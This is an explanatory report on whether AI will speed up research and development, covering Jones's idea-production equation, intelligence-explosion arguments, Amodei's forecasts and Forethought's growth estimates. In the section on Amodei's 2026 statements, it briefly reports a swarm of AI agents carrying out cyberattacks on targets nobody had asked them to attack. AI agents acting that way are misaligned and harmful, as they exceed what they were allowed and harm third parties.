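# Whether AI will accelerate research and development: the arguments and the evidence

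## What it means for AI to accelerate research and development

Research and development (R and D) is the work of finding new knowledge and turning it into working methods, products and processes. Instruments and computers have sped up parts of this work, but human researchers have always set its pace because they had to decide what to try and make sense of the results. AI systems now make some of those decisions. Some researchers and AI company leaders expect that once AI can make most of them, progress that would have taken decades will take years.

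Acceleration here means a rise in the rate of progress. A technology that improves by 30 percent every year is progressing fast, but it accelerates only if that rate rises, say to 45 percent the next year and 70 percent the year after. Whether AI will cause such a rise is unresolved, even for AI research itself. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on automating AI research. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), the experts disagreed about whether AI progress would speed up or level off. They also started from different assumptions about how AI research works, so CSET doubted that new data alone would settle the disagreement.

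### Three forms of the claim

AI could speed up research on AI. CSET counts any scientific or engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems as AI R&D. Most of that work happens on computers, where AI can already write code, run tests and read the results. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an "intelligence explosion" as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, in contrast to the rapid but largely steady progress of recent years. A software intelligence explosion would be one driven by better software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. Software is the faster route because a company can use an improved model to develop its successor almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

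AI could also speed up research in most other fields, from medicine to materials. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued for a version of this in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) call the extreme case a technology explosion. Finally, AI and robots could speed up physical production by building more robots and factories, which would build still more, a process MacAskill and Moorhouse call an industrial explosion.

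None of these guarantees the others. Chan and colleagues point out that even if AI research sped up enormously and yielded systems better than any human scientist, technology in general might not advance much faster, because experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains and new products must comply with regulation. The new systems might also have the wrong skills. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish narrow capabilities, such as finding better training algorithms, from the broad ones that make AI valuable across the economy. A company could improve the narrow capabilities quickly while the broad ones lagged.

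AI could also speed up research in other fields without speeding up AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect roughly a century of technological progress in a decade once AI meaningfully substitutes for human researchers, even if AI never speeds up its own improvement and computing power stops growing.

Physical production and R&D can also accelerate independently of each other. New designs do not build a factory by themselves, and machines that build copies of themselves could multiply output using existing designs. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, who hold that fully automating production would dramatically raise economic growth by itself, while automating R&D would hasten that change but might not cause it alone.

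### The production of ideas

Most of the arguments about faster research start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. MacAskill and Moorhouse write it like this:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \alpha S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

$A$ is the level of technology and $\dot{A}$ is how much it rises per unit of time, so the left side is the growth rate of technology. $S$ is research effort, which is measured in human researchers in the original model. Here it also includes AI systems doing research and the computing power and equipment they use. $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the scale.

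The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) describes how the growth rate changes when more researchers work at the same time. If $\lambda$ were 1, doubling research effort would double the growth rate. Economists often put it below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some valuable projects are hard to split up. With $\lambda$ at 3/4, a value that MacAskill and Moorhouse try, doubling research effort multiplies the growth rate by about 1.7.

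The exponent $\beta$ (beta) measures how much harder or easier further progress becomes as knowledge accumulates. When it is positive, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last, which economists call diminishing returns to research. At a $\beta$ of 1, a technology that is twice as advanced grows half as fast for the same effort. At zero, a fixed group of researchers would keep the technology growing at a constant rate. Below zero, past discoveries would help so much that growth would speed up without extra effort.

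The long-run effect of research effort depends on the ratio of the two, $r = \lambda/\beta$, which *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, calls returns to research effort. If research effort grows steadily for long enough, technology eventually grows at $r$ times that rate. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites an estimate of $r$ of about 0.32 for productivity in the US economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse put growth in research effort at about 4 percent a year between 1930 and 2015. Multiplying the two gives productivity growth of roughly 1.3 percent a year, which would drift towards zero if the research workforce stopped growing. But better AI itself adds research effort, and an $r$ above 1 for AI software would let fully automated AI research keep speeding up.

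These estimates are uncertain because the number of researchers has grown as technology has advanced. That makes it hard to tell crowding (a low $\lambda$) from harder problems (a high $\beta$), and assuming more of one lowers the estimate of the other. The form of the equation is also uncertain. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a version in which old ideas never make new ones harder to find, but the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of research effort. Going from a thousand researchers to a million would then only double the growth rate. In the standard equation, with $\lambda$ at 3/4, the same change raises it about 178-fold at first, but the gain then disappears as problems get harder. The historical data include nothing close to a thousandfold jump in research effort, so the choice between these equations is partly a guess.

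The best-known evidence for diminishing returns comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compares the growth of various technologies with the number of researchers working on them. For decades, engineers had doubled the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. By the time of the study, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

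Farming shows much the same pattern. According to Clancy, who writes the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, the study found that R&D on corn and soybean yields grew sixfold on a broad count that includes pesticides and fertilisers, and more than twentyfold on a narrow count of breeding and genetic engineering. Yet yields grew no faster. Cotton and wheat fit the pattern less well because research spending on them stayed roughly flat for long periods.

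Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, accept that research effort in agriculture has risen a great deal relative to productivity growth, but deny that this proves researchers have become less productive. The OECD explains that much depends on the test used, since Bloom and colleagues ask whether constant effort yields constant percentage gains, while some critics think constant absolute gains are the fairer test. If research adds two bushels an acre every year, the gain is 2 percent at 100 bushels but only 1 percent at 200, even though researchers have delivered the same amount each year. This objection weakens the case for saying ideas are "harder to find", but it affects the forecast less, because constant absolute gains from constant effort are the case where $\beta$ equals 1, and steady percentage growth still needs ever more research effort.

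### Elasticity, substitutes and complements

The exponent $\lambda$ is an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the other inputs stay the same. If a café adds 10 percent more tables and sells about 5 percent more meals, the elasticity of meals with respect to tables is about 0.5. Elasticities multiply along a chain of effects, which makes them useful for analyzing feedback loops. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1 percent improvement in AI algorithms makes AI 0.5 percent more capable, and that each 1 percent gain in capability speeds up work on algorithms by 0.8 percent. The improvement then speeds up further work on algorithms by 0.4 percent.

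An elasticity can change as inputs grow, and whether it rises or falls depends on whether the inputs are substitutes or complements. Substitutes can replace each other. Gas and electricity can both heat a house, so enough electricity makes up for having no gas. Complements only work together. A workshop with a thousand bicycle frames and ten wheels can finish only five bicycles, even if it gets a thousand more frames. The wheels are the bottleneck, a necessary input that limits output because it has not grown with the others.

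*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) models the production of ideas as many tasks, some of which machines can do. If the tasks are complements and machines take over a fixed share, technology gets a one-time boost but, under ordinary diminishing returns, grows no faster in the long run than before, because the tasks left to people limit progress. If the tasks are good substitutes, people are not necessary, and adding machines is enough for explosive growth.

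In an intermediate case, which may be closer to what automation has looked like so far, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The same researchers then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so the effort going into each one keeps growing without new hires, and technology grows faster for as long as that continues. Aghion and colleagues think it is natural to assume that tasks are complements. They point to farming and manufacturing, whose share of the economy shrank after their productivity grew quickly, leaving growth to depend on essential activities that are slow to improve.

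### From Good's machine to self-sustaining acceleration

The idea that AI would speed up its own improvement is older than these models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. Good called the outcome an intelligence explosion.

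The argument that machines designing better machines will lead to an intelligence explosion needs another premise, about how much each generation improves on the last. If the second machine is 10 percent better than the first, the third is 5 percent better than the second, and the gain keeps halving, the machines level off at about 21 percent better than the first, even though each one designs a better successor. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers made the missing premise explicit. Cunningham quotes it as the "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Three years later Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, recast the problem as one of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence comes from using intelligence to build minds.

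In growth economics, Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite within a finite time. In their model, fully automating the production of goods causes a Type I explosion if technology keeps improving at an ordinary rate. Fully automating the production of ideas causes a Type II explosion if existing ideas help in finding new ones. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the Type II result is best interpreted as growth speeding up until it reaches a limit the model leaves out.

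Many people now call the loop in Good's argument "recursive self-improvement", but they define the term so differently that it either began long ago or has not begun, depending on the definition. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, found that some writers apply the term to any feedback from AI capabilities to AI improvement, while others apply it only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, objects that Yudkowsky originally meant something narrower still, a single AI rewriting the algorithm it runs on.

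Cunningham and colleagues avoid the phrase for this reason and ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. The rest of this report uses that term instead of "recursive self-improvement", and uses "software intelligence explosion" for the case where the acceleration is large and comes from software alone. Neither is the same as full automation, because a company could hand all of its AI research to AI and still see progress slow if ideas got harder to find faster than the AI researchers improved.

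### Delay and throughput

"Faster research" can mean that each project takes less time from start to finish (a shorter delay) or that more projects finish each year (a higher throughput). An institute that always has 100 five-year clinical trials under way finishes an average of 20 a year. With the money and staff to run 1,000 at a time, it would eventually finish 200 a year, but a patient waiting for a particular drug would wait just as long. If the institute instead cut each trial to one year and still ran 100 at a time, it would finish 100 a year, and each result would arrive four years sooner.

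Extra throughput helps most when projects are independent and can run at once. When each project needs the result of the one before, delay limits progress, so three five-year projects take fifteen years however many laboratories are free. Some AI research works this way. Chan and colleagues note that training a large model can take three months or more. A company that waited for each model before designing the next could produce at most four generations a year, even with a million AI researchers.

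The ideas equation has no term for delay, so research effort raises growth immediately. It accounts for work that people cannot do side by side only through a $\lambda$ below 1. A forecast that multiplies the number of researchers and calculates the resulting growth rate is therefore mainly a forecast of throughput. How much delay would also fall depends on how much of each project is thinking and how much is waiting for a cell culture to grow or a training run to end.

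## Amodei's argument from the returns to intelligence

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. This is the best-known forecast of AI-driven science, and it depends on how much of research is thinking and how much is waiting. Amodei began his career as a biologist, and his company now sells the kind of AI that the forecast is about. He called his predictions guesses and suggested that a group of specialists write a better version.

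### Powerful AI

The 5 to 10 years begin when "powerful AI" arrives. Amodei thought this could happen as early as 2026 or take much longer, and he set aside the question of timing. Powerful AI is his term for a system, probably similar in form to today's language models, that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and engineering. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, such as ordering materials or directing an experiment, and it can work alone on a task for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment remotely.

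Amodei also assumes that the computers that trained the system could run millions of copies of it, each thinking and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could work separately or together, as human colleagues do. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Even one million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as ten million people. This assumption nearly eliminates any shortage of thinking, so his forecast depends on what else limits science.

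Amodei rejects two simple views of how much powerful AI would speed up progress. The first is that it would transform the world within seconds or days, because smarter systems would build still smarter ones and solve every scientific and practical problem almost at once. He objects that hardware takes time to build and biological experiments take time to run. The second is that better-than-human intelligence would add very little, because missing data and social obstacles already limit progress. Amodei notes that the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matthew Yglesias have raised this as a serious concern, though he doubts that they fully believe it. He replies that he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would drastically speed up progress, especially if they could act in the world as well as analyze it.

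### What limits the returns to intelligence

To find a position between these extremes, Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. The marginal return to an input is the extra output from adding a little more of it while everything else stays the same. Amodei proposes asking about the marginal return to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. The answer depends on which other inputs are complements to intelligence, because those become the bottlenecks once intelligence is plentiful. He lists five of these complements.

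The first limit is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to run one after another because each builds on the last. A large project such as developing a cure for cancer may therefore have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce.

Another limit is the need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories, but accelerators produce too little data to choose between them. A far more intelligent physicist might not do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

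Some systems are also too complex to predict, however good the analysis. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the starting point grow exponentially. If errors double every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Amodei expects even very powerful AI to predict such systems only slightly further ahead than people and computers already can.

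Constraints from humans include laws, habits and the behavior of governments. AI could get around some of them by breaking the law or harming people, but Amodei assumes that a well-designed AI would not do so. He says regulation or misplaced fears have greatly reduced the impact of technologies that work, such as nuclear power and supersonic flight.

Physical laws are the last limit. Nothing travels faster than light, for example, and a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimeter before they become unreliable.

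Most of these limits weaken with time. A biologist who needs an animal experiment this month has to wait for it, but over several years AI might develop a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish. It might also help build the bigger accelerator or improve the system of clinical trials. Physical laws are the exception. Amodei therefore expects other inputs to severely limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but less so as AI finds ways around them. In economists' terms, he expects some inputs to be complements to intelligence in the short run, but expects intelligence to partly substitute for them in the long run.

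In a footnote, Amodei applies the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. He thinks this will probably happen but will matter less than people might imagine, because even a much smarter AI eventually runs into limits that more intelligence cannot remove.

### From ten times the discoveries to a compressed century

Amodei develops the argument in most detail for biology. He expects powerful AI to be a virtual biologist that does the whole job, not just a tool for analyzing data. It would design experiments and run them through laboratory robots, or tell people which ones to run, much as a senior scientist directs graduate students. It would also invent new ways to measure things. This is his answer to the many biologists who have doubted that AI could help them much because they think it can analyze data better but cannot produce more or better data.

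Amodei then estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries account for more than half of all progress in biology. Most are methods for measuring living things or changing them precisely. CRISPR, for example, lets scientists edit genes, and optogenetics lets them make a neuron fire by shining a light on it. Such methods matter because they ease two of the limits on Amodei's list, the lack of good data and the complexity of living things.

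Amodei argues that more researchers with more talent could make these discoveries at least ten times as often. The same people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries could also have come earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it for general gene editing. Successful projects have often been small efforts that few people thought promising, so money was not the main thing they needed. Most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once. Amodei also points to AlphaFold, an AI system for predicting the structures of proteins, as proof that AI can succeed where decades of careful physical modeling fell short.

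At ten times the usual rate, 5 to 10 years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress. Amodei calls this the "compressed 21st century", in which biology and medicine would advance by a century within a few years of powerful AI being developed. He expects clinical trials to fit into that period because drugs that work very well are quicker to test.

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very skeptical of 100 years in one, even though both are at least a hundred times the normal rate. The difference is the delay from experiments that must be done in sequence. If a century of progress needs eight rounds of six-month experiments, each depending on the one before, it will take four years however clever the researchers are. Ten years would leave time for 20 rounds, and researchers could run many separate lines of work in parallel.

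For the compressed century, Amodei predicts the prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, a possible 95 percent cut in cancer cases and deaths, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He says the list is not based on any rigorous method. The historical trends he cites do not always support predictions this large. He says cancer death rates are falling by about 2 percent a year. Another 50 to 100 years at that pace would cut them by 64 to 87 percent, and a 95 percent cut would take nearly 150 years. Life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75, but Amodei acknowledges that this came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially among children. Slowing aging is a different problem, but he still uses the long-run trend to suggest that science would solve it.

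### Confidence outside biology

Amodei makes the same forecast for neuroscience as for biology, for the same reasons. He adds that what researchers learn about artificial neural networks should help explain biological ones, because artificial networks are far easier to experiment on. He guesses that most mental illness could be cured or prevented, but he is less sure about conditions that involve the structure of the brain, such as psychopathy. He has worked in neuroscience, though he says he is not an expert in psychiatric disease.

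Amodei is less confident about economic development. Inventing a treatment mostly takes intelligence, but getting it to everyone also depends on institutions, corruption and people's willingness to take it. He thinks perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He also describes a "dream scenario", which he says would not happen by default, where developing countries' economies grow by 20 percent a year, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology.

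Amodei does not forecast faster progress on peace and government. He sees no strong reason to think AI will favor democracy the way he expects it to favor health, because both sides in a conflict can use it. If a government and its opponents both get smarter advisers, neither necessarily gains an advantage.

### How much of the argument is evidence

Amodei's examples from the history of biology are some evidence that talent matters, but much weaker evidence that talent is the main thing in short supply. The examples are all successes, and he does not compare them with talented teams whose experiments were slow or failed. A scientist with one famous discovery also tends to attract money, students and equipment, which could help explain a second. The 25-year wait for CRISPR does not show that only cleverness was missing, because biologists needed experiments as well as insight to find out what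 the bacterial system did before they could repurpose it. AlphaFold is stronger evidence because AI actually outdid human methods, but Amodei himself calls it a narrow tool in a narrow domain.

Amodei's numbers are judgments. He gives no count to support his estimate of one major discovery a year or the share of progress he credits to such discoveries, and he calls the tenfold rate a guess.

The conclusion also depends on how discoveries turn into progress. Suppose major discoveries account for half of progress, and only they come ten times as fast. If the two halves add together, progress is 5.5 times as fast, and ten years bring 55 years of progress, which is still within Amodei's range. But if every advance needs a discovery and then an equally long period of follow-up work that does not speed up, progress is only about 1.8 times as fast, and ten years bring about 18 years of progress.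 Amodei avoids this result by saying that everything else in biology mostly follows from the major discoveries, and by having the virtual biologist do the follow-up work too. That is reasonable if the follow-up work is mostly thinking, but less so if most of the time is spent waiting.

Amodei does not say what happens if major discoveries get harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues found for progress in several other fields. Millions of AI researchers could make up for a lot of extra difficulty, as long as the difficulty is in the thinking. If each new discovery also needs more experiments or larger machines, extra researchers help less.

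Some critics think the forecast is too cautious. Amodei imagines millions of AI systems somewhat smarter than the best people, then considers the next 5 to 10 years almost as if AI stopped improving at that level. If the systems kept getting smarter and more numerous, the later years should bring far more progress than the early ones. His footnote on AI improving AI partly answers this by giving a reason for the returns to intelligence to fall. But it gives no estimate of how fast they fall, so it cannot show that tenfold is a better guess than threefold or fiftyfold.

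### Amodei's statements in 2026

By January 2026 Amodei gave much more weight to AI's role in its own improvement. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the dangers of powerful AI, he repeated the 2024 definition and said that such a system could be one to two years away, or considerably further. AI was writing much of Anthropic's code by then, and he said this was already substantially speeding up the company's work on its next systems. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put AI's share of the programming for the company's products at 90 percent. Amodei thought AI might be only one to two years from building its next generation on its own.

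Amodei also broadened his forecast for science, from a compressed century of biology and medicine in 2024 to a century of "scientific and economic progress", which he wrote in January 2026 that the world would likely get in a decade. He also wrote that the earlier essay had suggested sustained economic growth of 10 to 20 percent a year, but in that essay 20 percent was the dream scenario for developing countries. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called the new essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. That is fair for Amodei's general outlook, but his new claims about progress and growth go further than the 2024 argument supports.

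Amodei's timetable for curing disease barely changed between 2024 and 2026. The 2024 essay put the compressed century 7 to 12 years away if powerful AI came early, which meant 2031 to 2036. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) said that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, which gives the same dates. But by his own account, powerful AI had not arrived by that summer. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) had said that it was likely if AI kept improving with computing power for another year or two as it had before. Counting 5 to 10 years from its arrival would put the cures slightly later.

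Amodei's view of whether to slow AI down changed much more. In January he called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". In September he called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of models. The other was that a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack.

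In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legal speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", though he still considered a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. He said AI models could not yet build their successors without people but might be able to soon.

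The 2026 warnings are consistent with the 2024 footnote, because AI could improve very quickly while biologists still waited for cells to grow. By Amodei's reasoning, a faster loop would mainly bring powerful AI sooner, and the limits he listed would still determine how fast other sciences moved afterwards.

Amodei has a large financial interest in people believing that AI will be this powerful. In 2024 he wrote that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about AI's benefits, and gave this as one reason Anthropic had said little about them. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion, and the company listed its shares in November. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race Amodei wanted to slow and was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf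 argued that society should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power, even if the concern was genuine. Caution did not hurt Anthropic's share price at first, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the shares jumped on news of a delay.

None of this refutes Amodei's argument, but it is a reason to want outside evidence for the parts that rest on his judgment or on what he sees inside Anthropic. There is now some outside evidence for the speed-up in AI development. According to The Straits Times, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. No comparable measurement supports the tenfold rate of discovery in biology.

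## Forethought's argument from the growth of AI research effort

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, makes a forecast similar to Amodei's but bases it on growth rates. Its March 2025 paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, forecasts a century of progress in a decade across technology as a whole, not just biology. The forecast rests on AI research effort growing far faster than human research effort, so total effort would grow much faster once AI effort equals human effort.

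A "century" here means the progress technology would make in a hundred years if the number of researchers kept growing at about 4 percent a year. The paper gives a number for nearly every step, so readers can change an assumption and see whether the conclusion still holds.

### How fast AI research effort is growing

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would contribute as much. They estimate its growth from three trends:

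- Training compute, the amount of computation that goes into the largest training runs, had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010.
- Algorithmic efficiency was improving about threefold a year, so training a model to a given level took a third as much computation as the year before. Together with the growth in training compute, this had the same effect as increasing computation more than tenfold a year.
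- The computing power available for running models, as opposed to training them, was growing about 2.5-fold a year.

To turn better training into more researchers, Forethought assumes that companies use all of the improvement to make models of a fixed ability cheaper to run. Judging by prices, the cost of running such models falls roughly tenfold a year. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 for a million tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) from GPT-3.5, and less than three years later a model that scored better on a broad test of knowledge cost about $0.04. If models become ten times cheaper to run and computing power grows 2.5-fold each year, companies can run 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before.

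Forethought considers 25-fold a low estimate because companies could also make each AI researcher smarter. The estimate also leaves out improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools. Anthropic informally estimated that these improvements add another threefold a year.

The paper says that AI effort is growing 600 times faster than human effort, which is the ratio of their annual growth rates, 2,400 percent and 4 percent. Doubling times give a more useful comparison. AI effort doubles about every two and a half months and human effort about every 18 years, so AI effort doubles roughly 80 times as often.

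The 25-fold figure may be too high. Part of the fall in prices comes from better chips, which also contribute to the growth in computing power, so multiplying the two together double-counts some progress. A footnote in the paper also gives a rule under which halving the cost of running a model takes four times as much effective training compute. By that rule, a tenfold increase in effective training compute cuts the cost only to about a third, and the number of AI researchers would grow about eightfold a year.

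### Parity and the decade after it

Parity is the point at which AI contributes as much to research as doubling the number of human researchers would. Suppose human effort is 100 units and AI effort grows 25-fold a year. Two years before parity, AI adds 0.16 units, too little to notice in the overall pace of technology. A year before parity it adds 4 units, at parity 100, and a year later 2,500. Slow growth in total research effort so far is therefore little evidence against the forecast.

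If the number of expert-level AI researchers started at 100,000 and grew 25-fold a year, it would match the world's roughly 10 million human researchers in about 17 months. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought parity was likely within two decades and possible well within one. MacAskill told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that human-level AI within three to five years was a serious possibility.

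Calculations by Chan and colleagues suggest that AI effort could pass parity in a single jump. They estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI's models could do the daily work of 20 million human researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current models, and that OpenAI would use all of this computing power for research instead of serving customers.

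For the ten years after parity, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two scenarios:

| | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No growth | 2x a year (1,000x in total) |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5x a year (10,000x) | 5x a year (10 million x) |
| Computing power for running models | 2x a year (1,000x) | 2.5x a year (10,000x) |
| AI research effort | 5x a year (10 million x) | 25x a year (100 trillion x) |
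| Human researchers | 1.04x a year | 1.04x a year |

In the conservative scenario, AI reaches parity only after a shortage of electricity has stopped the largest training runs from growing, and using AI to do AI research does not start a self-sustaining software feedback loop. In the aggressive scenario, AI reaches parity soon and the feedback loop does start.

Forethought claims, and repeats in its summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, that computing power could stop growing entirely. The conservative scenario is less strict, because it assumes that the computing power for running models still doubles every year. If that stopped too, AI research effort would grow 10,000-fold over the decade instead of ten millionfold.

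### The arithmetic of a century in a decade

Without AI, a century of 4 percent growth would multiply human research effort by about 50. To make the same progress in ten years, technology has to improve ten times as fast at every stage. In the ideas equation, the difficulty of the next idea depends only on how advanced technology already is, so each stage is as hard as it would have been anyway. The whole tenfold speed-up must therefore come from $S^{\lambda}$, the term for research effort, which means multiplying effort by $10^{1/\lambda}$ at every stage:

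$$\frac{S_{\text{end}}}{S_{\text{start}}} = 1.04^{100} \times 10^{1/\lambda}$$

If doubling the researchers doubles the rate of progress ($\lambda = 1$), the extra factor is 10 and effort has to grow about 500-fold in total. If doubling them multiplies the rate by only the square root of two ($\lambda = 1/2$), the extra factor is 100 and the total is about 5,000-fold. With the paper's value of $\lambda = 3/4$, the total is about 1,100-fold. The paper first gives "600 or more" and later uses roughly 1,000.

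These totals assume that effort jumps at the start of the decade. If it rises smoothly, the first few years contribute little, and the required total at the paper's $\lambda$ is about 2,700-fold. The conservative scenario's total, ten millionfold, is far above all of these.

Progress rises less than proportionally with the surplus, because ideas keep getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the conservative scenario would bring more than 300 years of progress in the decade. Solving their equation for smooth growth gives about 280 years, and each further tenfold increase in effort adds only a little over 50.

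Forethought also says that total research effort would grow far faster than before even if AI progress slowed a hundredfold. That is true, since effort would grow by about 24 percent a year instead of 4 percent. But the same equation then gives only about 19 years of progress in a decade, so the claim that research will speed up requires much weaker assumptions than the claim that it will speed up tenfold.

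### Whether AI can replace human researchers

The calculation treats AI effort as interchangeable with human effort, but AI could reach parity, as the paper defines it, without being interchangeable. If AI did half of all research tasks almost instantly and could not do the other half, research would go about twice as fast, much as if the number of researchers had doubled. That would count as parity. Yet adding millions more AI researchers would speed up research very little, because humans would still have to do the other half. The forecast therefore requires AI that can do almost all the thinking in research, a stronger condition that the paper also describes.

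The economist Benjamin Jones makes a similar point about individual fields in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2026). In his model, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strongly the remaining tasks limit the field's overall progress. The growth of AI effort mostly affects AI's productivity at the tasks it performs. By September 2026, AI still could not do every task even in AI research. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers could complete in hours or days.

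It is also uncertain how to convert better training into a number of researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that making AI cheaper to run works like adding AI researchers, whereas making it more capable does not by itself add any. That supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's decision to count only efficiency, but companies also use better training to build more capable models. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how many researchers these gains in capability are worth, and that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

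Much of the disagreement among economists probably comes from this premise. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl say economists are far from a consensus on AI and growth, and cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity and output by at most about 0.55 percent over ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario raises productivity about fiftyfold, but over a decade that begins at parity. If parity is far enough away, Acemoglu could be right about the next ten years and MacAskill and Moorhouse about a later decade.

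### Whether the growth will continue

Most of the paper's growth rates now look slightly low. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that training compute is growing fivefold a year, compared with the paper's 4.5-fold. It also finds that the total computing power of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The paper's 2.5-fold figure was for running models only, so the two are not directly comparable.

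Estimates of software progress have risen more. Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of about 4.5 months for training efficiency, or more than sixfold growth a year, compared with threefold in Forethought's paper. They also report that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, whereas the paper gave a doubling time of seven months.

The growth in chips is harder to sustain. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI also attributes about a third of past scaling to longer training runs. It expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, when developers would do better to wait for improved chips and algorithms than to train for longer.

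Money also limits how fast computing power can grow. Epoch AI says that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that speeding up chip production further would take dramatic economic changes. Even the conservative scenario requires a thousand times more computing power for running models by the end of its decade. At the rate of improvement the paper cites, a dollar would buy about 20 times as much computation by then. Spending would therefore have to rise about 50-fold, to about $50 trillion a year, which is close to half of current world output.

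AI companies could get some of the extra computing power by moving chips from serving customers to research, and AI might make the economy much richer or chips much cheaper. For someone who expects neither a richer economy nor cheaper chips, the more relevant case is the one with no new chips, where the 10,000-fold growth comes entirely from software. Even that case may be optimistic, since Chan and colleagues warn that past software gains came while computing power was growing quickly and may have depended on it.

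### Thinking, equipment and waiting

Research also needs laboratories, materials and experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that these needs will slow progress but give three reasons for thinking they will not prevent a century's worth of progress in a decade.

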